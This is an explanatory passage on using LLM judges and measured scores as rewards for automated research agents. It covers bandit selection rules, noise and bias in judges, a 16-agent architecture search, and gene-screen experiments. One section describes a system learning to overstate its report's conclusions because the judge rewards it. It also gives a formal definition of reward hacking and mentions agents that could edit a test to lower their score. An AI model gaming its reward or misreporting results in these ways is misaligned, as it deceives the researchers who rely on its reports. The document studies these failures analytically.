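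A linear learner can introduce bias even when every reward is correct. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any algorithm with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems will have regret proportional to the number of rounds on some problem where a single action's reward departs from the linear formula. The algorithm tries that action too rarely to learn how good it is.

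### Picking the best of 100 ideas

Noise is harmful when a system scores many options and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a language model proposes 100 ideas whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge scores each idea once, with an independent error that has the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

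The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the top score averages about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true value and half from error, so on average half of the top score is error. The chosen idea is therefore worth about 1.77 on average, while the best of the 100 ideas is worth about 2.51.

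Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an idea worth 0 on average. Generating more ideas also still helps. With 1,000 of them, the top score averages about 4.58 and the chosen idea is worth about 2.29 on average.

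The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, here by half. This corrects the expected values, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one idea scores 3.0 from a judge whose errors have a variance of 4, and another scores 2.0 from a judge whose errors have a variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 3.0 × 1/5 = 0.6 and 2.0 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the second idea is the better choice despite its lower score.

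The scores in this example have a correlation of 0.71 with true value, which is somewhat higher than the correlation measured for a current judge. *InsightPro* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas have a correlation of 0.59 with those of human experts, who agree with one another about equally well. If the experts' scores were the true values, the chosen idea would be worth about 0.59 × 2.51 = 1.48.

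### What averaging removes

A laboratory can ask the judge to score every idea ten times and take the average. This divides the variance of the noise by ten but leaves the bias alone. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the error is noise, as the 100 ideas show:

| Source of the error variance | Value of the chosen idea, one score each | Value of the chosen idea, ten scores each |
|---|---|---|
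| All noise | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| Half noise, half bias | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| All bias | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Bias often seems to be the larger part of an LLM judge's error. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, compared three judges and found that their scores for the same answer differed two to four times as much as one judge's repeated scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors in repeated votes from the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another.

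Different judges help more, but they share some of their errors. If k judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.95, ten votes are worth 1.05. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten different judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had more similar errors than judges based on different models, but using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

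Some biases cancel when a comparison is repeated with the conditions reversed. If a judge favours whichever idea it reads first, showing it the pair in both orders gives each idea the advantage once. Arbuzov points out that this does not remove a preference for longer answers, since the same answer is longer in both orders.

Agreement among judges cannot show whether they share an error. If three judges all give an idea 0.8, it may be worth 0.8, or it may be worth 0.5 and all three overrate it by 0.3. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small set of human-labelled examples to correct a judge's average error. To choose between actions, though, a laboratory needs the error for each action. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits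 with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) estimates this by comparing the judge's score with the true reward whenever the learner sees both.

Research systems rarely include such a comparison. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 22 runnable systems from the LLM era and found none that demonstrated an externally validated check inside its research loop. The bias of these systems' judges is therefore mostly unknown.

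### Ranking and calibration

A judge can rank ideas well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it forecasts whether each of 20 ideas will beat the current best method. It gives ten ideas an 80% chance, and five of them succeed. It gives the other ten a 40% chance, and one succeeds. The judge ranked the better group higher, but it overstated both groups' chances by 30 percentage points.

A calibration curve shows this by plotting the share of forecasts that came true against their stated probability. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's forecasts came true 50% of the time when it stated 80%, and 10% of the time when it stated 40%, so both points lie well below the diagonal.

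The Brier score of a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if the idea succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while a 40% forecast adds 0.36 if the idea succeeds and 0.16 if it fails. For the 20 ideas, the average is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.16) / 20 = 0.26.

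| Forecasts | Better ten ideas | Other ten ideas | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 80% | 40% | 0.26 |
| Same chance for all | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| The judge, corrected | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |

Six of the 20 ideas succeeded, so a forecaster who gives every idea a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a better Brier score than the judge. But those forecasts can't help anyone choose an idea, because they are all the same. Subtracting 30 percentage points from each of the judge's forecasts keeps its ranking of the ideas and gives the best score of the three. A poor Brier score is therefore not enough reason to reject a judge, because a simple correction may fix the fault.

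A laboratory that will run ten of the 20 ideas regardless of the forecasts needs only the ranking. If an experiment is worth its cost only when its chance of success exceeds 60%, the laboratory also needs calibration, because the judge's forecasts would lead it to run ten experiments it should have skipped.

An LLM judge's rankings also tend to be more stable than its scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) rewrote the prompts for two judges of mathematical solutions and found that the scores shifted but the rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9.

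### When every idea gets a 7 or an 8

LLM judges often use only a small part of the scale. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that LLMs asked directly to score research ideas often give highly compressed scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often gave answers marked as preferred more than 8 out of 10, and those marked as rejected only slightly less. Compression is a bias that overrates poor ideas and underrates good ones. It need not change their order, but it makes UCB explore too much, because the exploration bonus doesn't shrink with the differences between rewards.

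Suppose a laboratory has tried a good direction, worth 0.8, 40 times and a poor one, worth 0.3, 10 times. The judge gives the good direction 8 out of 10 and the poor one 7.

| Direction | Tries | UCB1 bonus | True value + bonus | Judge's score + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

UCB1 stays with the good direction when the rewards are true values, but with the judge's scores it goes back to the poor one, and it will do so many more times. The judge's scores shrink the gap Δ between the two directions from 0.5 to 0.1. The number of tries UCB1 may need to rule out an inferior action grows with 1/Δ², so it may need 25 times as many. Each of those tries still yields 0.5 less scientific value than the good direction would. A judge that exaggerates differences instead makes the learner explore too little.

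A laboratory could stretch the scores back over the full range or make the bonus smaller. The variant of UCB1 that adapts to how much an action's rewards vary would partly make this correction automatically. But stretching also magnifies the noise, and it cannot restore distinctions that the judge never made. If a judge squeezes the range from 1 to 10 evenly into 7 to 8 and rounds to whole numbers, every idea worth less than 5.5 gets a 7. It is better to get more informative scores from the start. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) found that one model's scores for papers bunched around the average without guidelines and spread out much more with explicit criteria. *DeepInstructor* has the model write a comment first, then uses examples to turn the comment into a score.

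### From error to gaming

In all these examples, the judge makes mistakes without anyone trying to cause them. Gaming begins when a system changes its ideas in response to the scores, because it can then learn which of the judge's mistakes raise its scores.

Suppose a system can revise a report in two ways. Running a better control raises both the report's value and its score by 0.1. Overstating the conclusions lowers the value by 0.05 but raises the score by 0.3. A system that keeps the higher-scoring revision will overstate its conclusions, and it may do so again in the next report. It can arrive at this behavior by trial and error, without intending to deceive anyone.

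Judges tend to miss this kind of change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of statements that differed by a small edit. Some edits changed only the style or format, while others made a claim stronger than its evidence supported, for example by removing a "may". Human annotators confirmed which edits mattered. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. A judge like this looks reliable in a consistency test, but a system it scores can often overstate a result without losing reward.

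Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a proxy is open to gaming. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

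Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true reward 1) gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true reward 2), so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

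This condition is stricter than getting the ranking of actions right. Suppose three directions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a judge ranks them correctly but scores them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. A policy that picks the best direction 30% of the time and the worst 70% of the time averages 0.41 under both the true values and the judge's scores. Under the judge's scores, this policy beats always picking the middle direction (0.41 against 0.30), although the middle direction is actually worth more (0.50 against 0.41). A laboratory makes the same comparison when it chooses between a safe experiment and a risky one.

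Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner may choose among all such random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But they stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

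The number of ideas searched also matters. Afrin and Shihab show that if the system picks the idea the judge scores highest out of K, and the judge's errors are random draws with a limited spread, the expected loss compared with the best available idea grows no faster than √(log K), which is very slow. The same bound holds for a system that reacts to earlier scores only if its new ideas are no more likely to be overrated than the old ones. A system that has learned to overstate its conclusions breaks that condition, so the bound no longer applies.

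## Measured improvement as the reward in a search for model architectures

When an experiment returns a number, a program can calculate the reward from it without a judge. One well-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An LLM agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks a single score. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

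### Keeping whatever scores better

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) writes it as

bpb = −Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / number of bytes

where p is the probability the model gives to each token xᵢ (a word or part of a word). A lower score is better. Because the formula divides by bytes, the agent can change how the model splits text into tokens and still compare scores. An agent could also lower the score by editing the test, so the task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) allow changes to the training file only.

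Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, report that autoresearch lowered its score from about 0.991 to 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. They compared such agents with TPE, a conventional program for tuning settings, and gave every method three 24-hour searches. TPE averaged 0.9768, and the agent averaged 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. The best average, 0.9739, came from combining Opus 4.6 with a conventional optimiser. On a single metric that was quick to measure, conventional optimisation was hard to beat, and the language model helped most when combined with it.

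Autoresearch has no exploration bonus. It always continues from the best version so far, which is a problem if that version scored well by luck. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.038 between runs of the same recipe on a Mac mini, which completes only 20 training steps of the unchanged recipe in five minutes. That standard deviation is about three times the whole improvement from 0.991 to 0.978, although runs on the much faster processors used for those results are probably less noisy. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found the same problem in agents competing to train a model quickly. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real, because repeating a configuration changed the loss by more than most edits did.

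A record score set by luck also makes it harder for later candidates to win. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions and a rewrite is kept if it scores better. When a loop used the same 16 test questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

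The system in *AutoScientists* (2026) immediately accepts a new version that beats the record by more than twice the usual spread between identical runs. If the margin is smaller, the system repeats the run with a new random seed and accepts the version only if both runs beat the record. In Hu and Tang's loops, however, stricter acceptance rules did not lead to better final results than keeping whatever scored higher.

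### A team of 16 researchers

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy hopes to have agents emulate a research community instead of one PhD student. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) built a small community of this kind in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, in which 16 AI researchers share a budget of 80 iterations.

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text. The standard version stores an entry for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, and its designers must decide what to store, how to revise it and how to read it back. The team started from an existing design, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2).

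All 16 researchers are copies of the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each has a profile of about 2,000 words that describes the ideas and habits of one field, such as Bayesian filtering or computer cache design. Each researcher also keeps its own notes and conversation history and can read a shared record of all proposals and results.

An iteration begins when a UCB rule selects a researcher. The researcher looks through its own history and the shared record for a weakness to work on. It then writes a proposal with the equations of a new design, the reason the design should help, and a result that would count against it. One reviewer checks the mathematics and the computing cost. If the proposal passes, another reviewer judges whether it is new and worth testing. Neither reviewer knows who wrote the proposal. The researcher then revises it, or withdraws it if the criticism undermines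 the main idea.

Next, a separate agent writes the code, which must take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. The system then trains a model with about 150 million parameters from scratch. Every design gets the same total computation, so one that needs more computation per token trains on less text. Finally, the researcher compares the outcome with its hypothesis, updates its notes and shares the lessons with the team, even if the reviewers rejected the proposal or the code failed.

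### From three scores to a reward

Each trained model x gets three scores: L, its average error in predicting text; Q, its accuracy on common-sense questions; and R, its result on a quick test of retrieval, which means finding a fact hidden in a long text. The utility of the model is its average improvement over GDN2:

U(x) = ⅓ [ (L₀ − Lₓ)/s_L + (Qₓ − Q₀)/s_Q + (Rₓ − R₀)/s_R ]

L₀, Q₀ and R₀ are GDN2's scores, so GDN2 has a utility of 0. The constants s_L, s_Q and s_R put the three scores on a common scale. Liu and colleagues chose them from the variation they saw in preliminary experiments. The researcher's reward is

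r = max(0, U(x) − U(best so far))

where the best so far is the highest utility the team knew of when the iteration began. A rejected proposal or failed implementation earns 0.

To choose the next researcher, the team uses discounted UCB, which gives old rewards less weight. The score of researcher i after t completed iterations is

Aᵢ = r̄ᵢ + c √( ln(Σₖ Nₖ) / Nᵢ )

Nᵢ = Σⱼ γ^(t − tⱼ)  and  r̄ᵢ = Σⱼ γ^(t − tⱼ) rⱼ / Nᵢ

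The sums over j cover researcher i's completed iterations, and tⱼ is the position of iteration j in the team's order of completion. Nᵢ counts these iterations, giving less weight to older ones, and r̄ᵢ is a weighted average of their rewards. Liu and colleagues set c to 0.25 and γ to 2^(−1/32), so a result loses half its weight after 32 iterations.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, credit the rule to Kocsis and Szepesvári and analyse it for rewards that stay constant for a time and then change abruptly. In the architecture search, rewards change because each new record the team sets raises the standard, so a design that would have earned a large reward early on may earn nothing later.

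Here is an invented search with two researchers, A and B, who each take one turn before the rule takes over:

| Iteration | Researcher | Utility | Best before | Reward | A's next score | B's next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 3 | A | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 4 | A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
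| 5 | B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

A's early success earns it two more turns. Neither sets a record, so B's larger bonus then puts it ahead. The designs in iterations 2 and 3 are clearly better than GDN2 but receive no reward because A had already produced a slightly better one.

Suppose A's failure in iteration 4 showed that its design updated two parts of the memory in the wrong order, and B used this finding to set the record in iteration 5. B would get the whole reward of 0.15, and A would get zero for an informative failure, as the buffer control did in the enzyme example.

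Something similar happened in the actual search. One researcher added a vector to GDN2's memory matrix, and two others refined the idea. The next revision updated the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but weakened the other two scores. After studying that result, a researcher with a background in predictive representations reversed the order and produced the team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). In the main search, 54 proposals named an earlier candidate as their starting point, and 41 of them started from a different researcher's candidate.

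The selection rule also ignores context. It uses only past rewards, so if the latest results show a problem with forgetting, the specialist in long-term memory is no more likely to be chosen next. Once selected, the language model takes context into account by reading the record before deciding what to propose. A rule such as LinUCB could in principle learn which specialist suits which problem, but 80 iterations would give it very little data.

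The rule may not have been very selective either, because the bonus probably mattered much more than the reward for most researchers. If the iterations ran one at a time, the rewards in a search would add up to the final best utility, because each reward is the amount by which an iteration raised the record. That utility was 1.04 in the main search, which would average 0.013 per iteration. With turns spread evenly, each researcher's bonus after 80 iterations would be about 0.31. Up to eight iterations ran at once, so several researchers could earn a reward for beating the same record, but this could raise the average reward to about 0.10 at most.

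### One search per condition

Liu and colleagues compared the full system with three variants that each left out one feature. Under uniform selection, the researchers took turns in a fixed order. The last column shows how many designs had higher utility than the design they were based on.

| Condition | Best utility | Models evaluated | Better than starting design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
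| Uniform selection | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| No disciplinary backgrounds | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |

Each row is a single search of 80 iterations. The search with uniform selection and the search without private memory reuse the first 16 iterations of the main search, so they are not fully independent of it. If none of the three features made any difference, the full system would still come first about a quarter of the time.

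Searches can differ a great deal by chance, as Cai and colleagues found when they ran one agent repeatedly. In the architecture search, the full system's place in the table depends on a single design, which it found in iteration 68. Uniform selection did better than the adaptive rule on the measure in the last column (33% against 22%), although a good starting design is harder to improve on.

Liu and colleagues conclude that backgrounds, private memory and adaptive selection all help. The results are consistent with this, and the gap between 1.04 and 0.54 is large. But separating the effect of each feature from luck would require several searches per condition. The comparison shows that a team organised this way can find a design with a much higher search score than GDN2.

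### What the search score measured

After the search, Liu and colleagues tested CFDN more thoroughly, still at 150 million parameters:

| Test | GDN2 | CFDN | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, during the search | 28.91% | 50.00% | +21.09 |
| Retrieval, full test | 25.79% | 29.76% | +3.97 |
| Common sense, during the search | 44.48% | 44.63% | +0.15 |
| Common sense, full test | 43.60% | 43.29% | −0.31 |

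Less than a fifth of the retrieval gain remained on the full test. That test includes some longer texts, but they explain little of the difference, because the gain was only 5.0 points on the lengths that both tests cover.

The more important difference is how the tests check an answer. During the search, the program gave the model the first token of the correct answer, then checked whether its top choice for each remaining token was right, given the correct tokens before it. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself. On one task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98.44% during the search and 1.00% in the full test, where GDN2 scored 19.20%. Apparently, CFDN could hardly ever start an answer correctly, even though it could finish one when given the beginning.

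CFDN's reward depends heavily on which retrieval test is used. The published scores of CFDN and two older designs determine the three scaling constants, which imply that retrieval contributed about 0.77 to CFDN's utility of 1.04. Using the gain from the full retrieval test instead of the quick one, on the same scale, would lower the utility to about 0.41. The best designs from the other searches might lose just as much, so it is unclear whether the ranking of the four conditions would change.

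The team evaluated 63 models and picked the one with the highest utility. This favours designs that the quick retrieval test overrates, whether or not any researcher games the test deliberately. Averaging cannot remove this bias, and it can arise even when the reward is an exact measurement.

CFDN's improvement in language modelling held up better. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 34.93 to 33.84 on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, and from 54.74 to 52.33 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Liu and colleagues then trained both designs at about 1.3 billion parameters:

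| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common sense | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Retrieval, artificial texts | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval, real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

CFDN had the best average on all five measures in a comparison that included two older designs. The test on real documents is especially useful because the search did not use it. But the average retrieval gains are small, and they combine large changes in both directions on individual tasks. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN improved from 18.8% to 50.4% on one artificial task and fell from 89.2% to 74.2% on another. The results also come from one training run per design. They are evidence of a modest improvement in language modelling and weaker evidence of better retrieval.

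### Rewarding language modelling alone

Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only language modelling, as autoresearch does. Its best design reached a perplexity of 46.40 on LAMBADA, much better than CFDN's 52.33. But it did worse than CFDN on WikiText (34.59 against 33.84), common sense (42.25% against 43.29%) and the full retrieval test (26.73% against 29.76%).

Perplexity averages over many tokens, so the few tokens that determine whether an answer is correct barely affect it, which is a good reason to measure other abilities separately. But the experiment again ran only one search per reward, and the design found with the narrower reward was no worse at retrieval than GDN2, which scored 25.79%. On the task where CFDN scored 1.00%, the design from the narrower search scored 33.40%. The broader reward introduced an error of its own because one of its three parts was a poor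 substitute for the ability it was supposed to measure.

Someone still has to notice such errors. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that focused too narrowly on its main metric. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each one mattered and having people check the work between runs reduced the problem, but the agent never raised a problem with the metric itself.

### Exploring less as the budget runs out

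The rule that selects researchers does not depend on how many iterations remain, whereas PrimeScientist concentrates on its most successful branches as its tokens run out. Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with an autoresearch loop that had the same token budget.

On FIRE-Bench, a set of 12 tasks in which agents try to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and autoresearch 0.702. PrimeScientist made about half as many research attempts (13.3 against 27.0 per task). It scored higher on six tasks, lower on four and the same on two. Much of its lead comes from one task, and without that task the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. Each system ran only one search per task.

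The reward on FIRE-Bench is an F1 score that compares the agent's conclusions with the published ones, and PrimeScientist's planner receives this score after each attempt. The planner can therefore move towards the known answer without finding better evidence for it. FIRE-Bench shows how well a system uses its budget when it has an accurate reward, but a new research question has no published conclusions to score against.

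On eight programming tasks from another benchmark, AutoLab, PrimeScientist averaged 0.482 and autoresearch 0.443. The lead comes entirely from one task, which is to build the smallest possible network that can play a simple board game. A network scores zero unless its moves are at least 95% accurate, and only PrimeScientist met this threshold. On the other seven tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.505 and autoresearch 0.506.

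Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller language model and three searches per method. Neither system passed the threshold in the board-game task, so both received zero reward, as in the architecture search, although their best networks reached 94.0% and 94.4% accuracy. On six other tasks, the average rewards were almost identical (0.4363 for PrimeScientist and 0.4359 for autoresearch), but PrimeScientist used 21.6 attempts per task instead of 28.4. It used the saved tokens for planning, which took 38% of its tokens in one breakdown. Planning more to run fewer experiments would be worthwhile when each one involves days of training, but it matters less when an experiment takes five minutes.

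It is less clear whether adapting to the budget caused any improvement. Yu and colleagues also compared the adaptive rule with versions whose preference for successful branches stayed fixed. The adaptive rule averaged 0.537 over three searches per task. The fixed versions, over two searches per task, averaged 0.502 with no preference, 0.452 with a moderate one and 0.507 with a strong one. It would be odd for a moderate preference to be worse than both extremes, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

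## Whether language models learn from measured feedback in cell experiments

A measured reward can guide a search only if it affects the choice of the next experiment. A UCB rule uses past rewards by construction, but a language model may not. Its training text contains a great deal of biology, so it could pick promising genes without using any earlier results, and a high score would then reflect only what it learned in training.

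In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin tried to separate the agents' prior knowledge from what they learned from feedback. They ran 800 simulated campaigns on existing laboratory data.

### Searching 8,000 genes

Cell Painting is a laboratory method that stains cells with fluorescent dyes. Software then measures thousands of features in images of the cells, such as the brightness or texture of the nucleus. The data come from JUMP, a public collection covering about 8,000 genes, each switched off individually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. For each of ten features, an agent had to find genes whose loss changes that feature.

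In bandit terms, each gene is an action. The context is the target feature, the list of untested genes and, for some agents, the results so far. The reward is 1 if the p-value for the gene's effect on the feature is below 0.05, and 0 otherwise. The agent picks 100 genes in each of ten rounds, so it tests about an eighth of the collection.

Only new hits count, so the agent can't find the best action and repeat it, as UCB1 would. Feedback helps only if the result for one gene helps predict the results for others. It often does, because many proteins work in groups. If losing one part of a protein complex changes the nucleus, losing another part may do the same.

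Wainrib and colleagues compared three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The zero-shot agent receives a list of the genes it has tested but no results. The second agent receives every result, plus the most common opening letters in the names of its hits, since related genes often have similar names. The third also receives the other features that some of the tested genes changed, and it keeps a list of hypotheses that it revises after each round. Each figure below averages ten runs on each of the ten features.

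| Method | Hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process with UCB | 19.5 |
| Zero-shot agent | 20.4 |
| Agent with results | 29.3 |
| Agent with results, other features and hypotheses | 31.4 |

The reported 53.4% gain from feedback is the third agent's improvement over the zero-shot agent. The second agent's gain was 44%, so most of the benefit came without the extra features and the list of hypotheses. The gain also varied widely across features. On one feature, the second agent found 43.1 hits and the zero-shot agent found 17.0, a difference that accounts for almost 30% of the total gain across the ten features. On the feature with the fewest hits, the second agent found 14.3 and the zero-shot agent found 12.8.

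The Gaussian process calculated how similar genes are from known interactions between their proteins. Wainrib and colleagues call it a deliberately conservative baseline and expect that richer descriptions of the genes would narrow the gap between it and the language model.

### What happened with false feedback

The comparison with the zero-shot agent has a weakness, because the agents' instructions differ in more than the results they include. Both sets of instructions mention "transcription machinery", but the second agent's also name specific gene families, such as TAF and POLR. In one published pair of runs, the second agent finished with 35 hits and the zero-shot agent with 28. Three of the seven extra hits came in the first round, before either agent had seen a result, and the second agent's hits in that round included TAF1 and POLR2A.

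A control with false feedback avoids this problem. It uses the second agent but shuffles the "hit" and "miss" labels within each batch, so the number of hits is right but they are attached to the wrong genes. The agent averaged 18.4 hits with shuffled labels and 29.3 with true ones, which is good evidence that the model used the results.

Shuffled feedback was also slightly worse than none (18.4 hits against 20.4), although that difference could easily be due to chance. On the three features with the fewest hits, the agent with shuffled feedback made between 26% and 41% fewer discoveries than the zero-shot agent, apparently because it spent its tests on gene families that only looked promising. False leads therefore probably explain some of the gap of 10.9 hits between true and shuffled feedback.

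The program looked up each result in a finished dataset, so the feedback had no added noise or delay, whereas some feedback in a real laboratory would be wrong. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be particularly favourable for learning. They also note that the model's training text may have included analyses of the same public data, which could inflate the zero-shot score.

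### An earlier study that found no learning

The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 20.1 hits zero-shot and 21.8 with feedback, a gain that was not statistically significant. When it had feedback, 45% of the genes it proposed were missing from the collection, and the program replaced them with random ones. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 was 9%.

Wainrib and colleagues suggest that these invalid proposals kept Sonnet 4.5 from acting on its reasoning. The invalid proposals may not be the whole explanation, because a third of Sonnet 4.5's proposals were also invalid without feedback, and it still found about as many hits as Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 may also be better at using a long record, and the study can't separate these causes.

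The difference between models helps explain an earlier negative result. Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BioDiscoveryAgent*, had introduced a language-model agent that chooses genes to test, and reported a 21% improvement over Bayesian optimisation. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, then checked whether that agent used its feedback. They ran a version of it for five rounds of 128 genes on five datasets, with either true or shuffled results. Averaged over the datasets, the numbers of hits were:

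| Language model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Random choice found 30.3 hits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found many more, but it did no better with true results than with shuffled ones, so its advantage must have come from prior knowledge. A linear UCB rule that used numerical descriptions of the genes averaged 84.2 hits, so the results did contain something to learn.

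Gupta and colleagues concluded that current language models do not design experiments from feedback in their prompts. That was a fair conclusion about the three models they tested, but all three are older than Sonnet 4.5, for which Wainrib and colleagues found no clear effect either. The tasks also differed. Gupta's agent could use results in four rounds, compared with nine for Wainrib's, and it had no list of the first letters of its hits. Its datasets measured other things, such as how much of an immune signalling protein a cell makes. Nobody has published a run of Sonnet 4.6 on Gupta's task, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the model.

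### Smaller gains on 20 other screens

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues repeated the test at the biotechnology company Genentech in *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026). They used more models and 20 other CRISPR experiments, again with ten rounds of 100 genes, and hid the results instead of shuffling them. Each model's score is the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random choice.

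| Language model | Results hidden | Results shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 14% |

Every model did better with feedback, but the gains were far below the 44% in the Cell Painting study. The set-up may partly explain the smaller gains. Edwards and colleagues included only experiments whose hits a Gemini model could partly predict from the description, which favours prior knowledge. Their sample prompt also tells the model to "use only your knowledge of biology", which does not encourage it to study the results. Even so, most of these models' performance did not depend on the rewards they observed.

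The study also shows a weakness in counting hits. One baseline ranks genes by how often they were hits in 1,349 earlier experiments and ignores the current one. It scored 2.87, higher than Qwen3.6 with feedback, but 99% of its hits were genes that cells generally need to survive. Losing such a gene disturbs a cell in many ways, so the gene often counts as a hit without revealing much about the process under study. An agent could therefore raise its reward by testing these genes first.

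### When the name of an action misleads

Gene names carry meaning for a language model, whereas UCB1 ignores the names of its actions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how meaningful names affect a model's choices in a bandit with three actions, whose rewards are always 75, 50 and 25. In one version, the actions are accurately named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In another, the names of the best and worst actions are swapped, and in a third, the names are random strings. A regret of 0 means that the model always chose the best action, and 1 means that it always chose the worst.

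| Language model | Fitting names | Random strings | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
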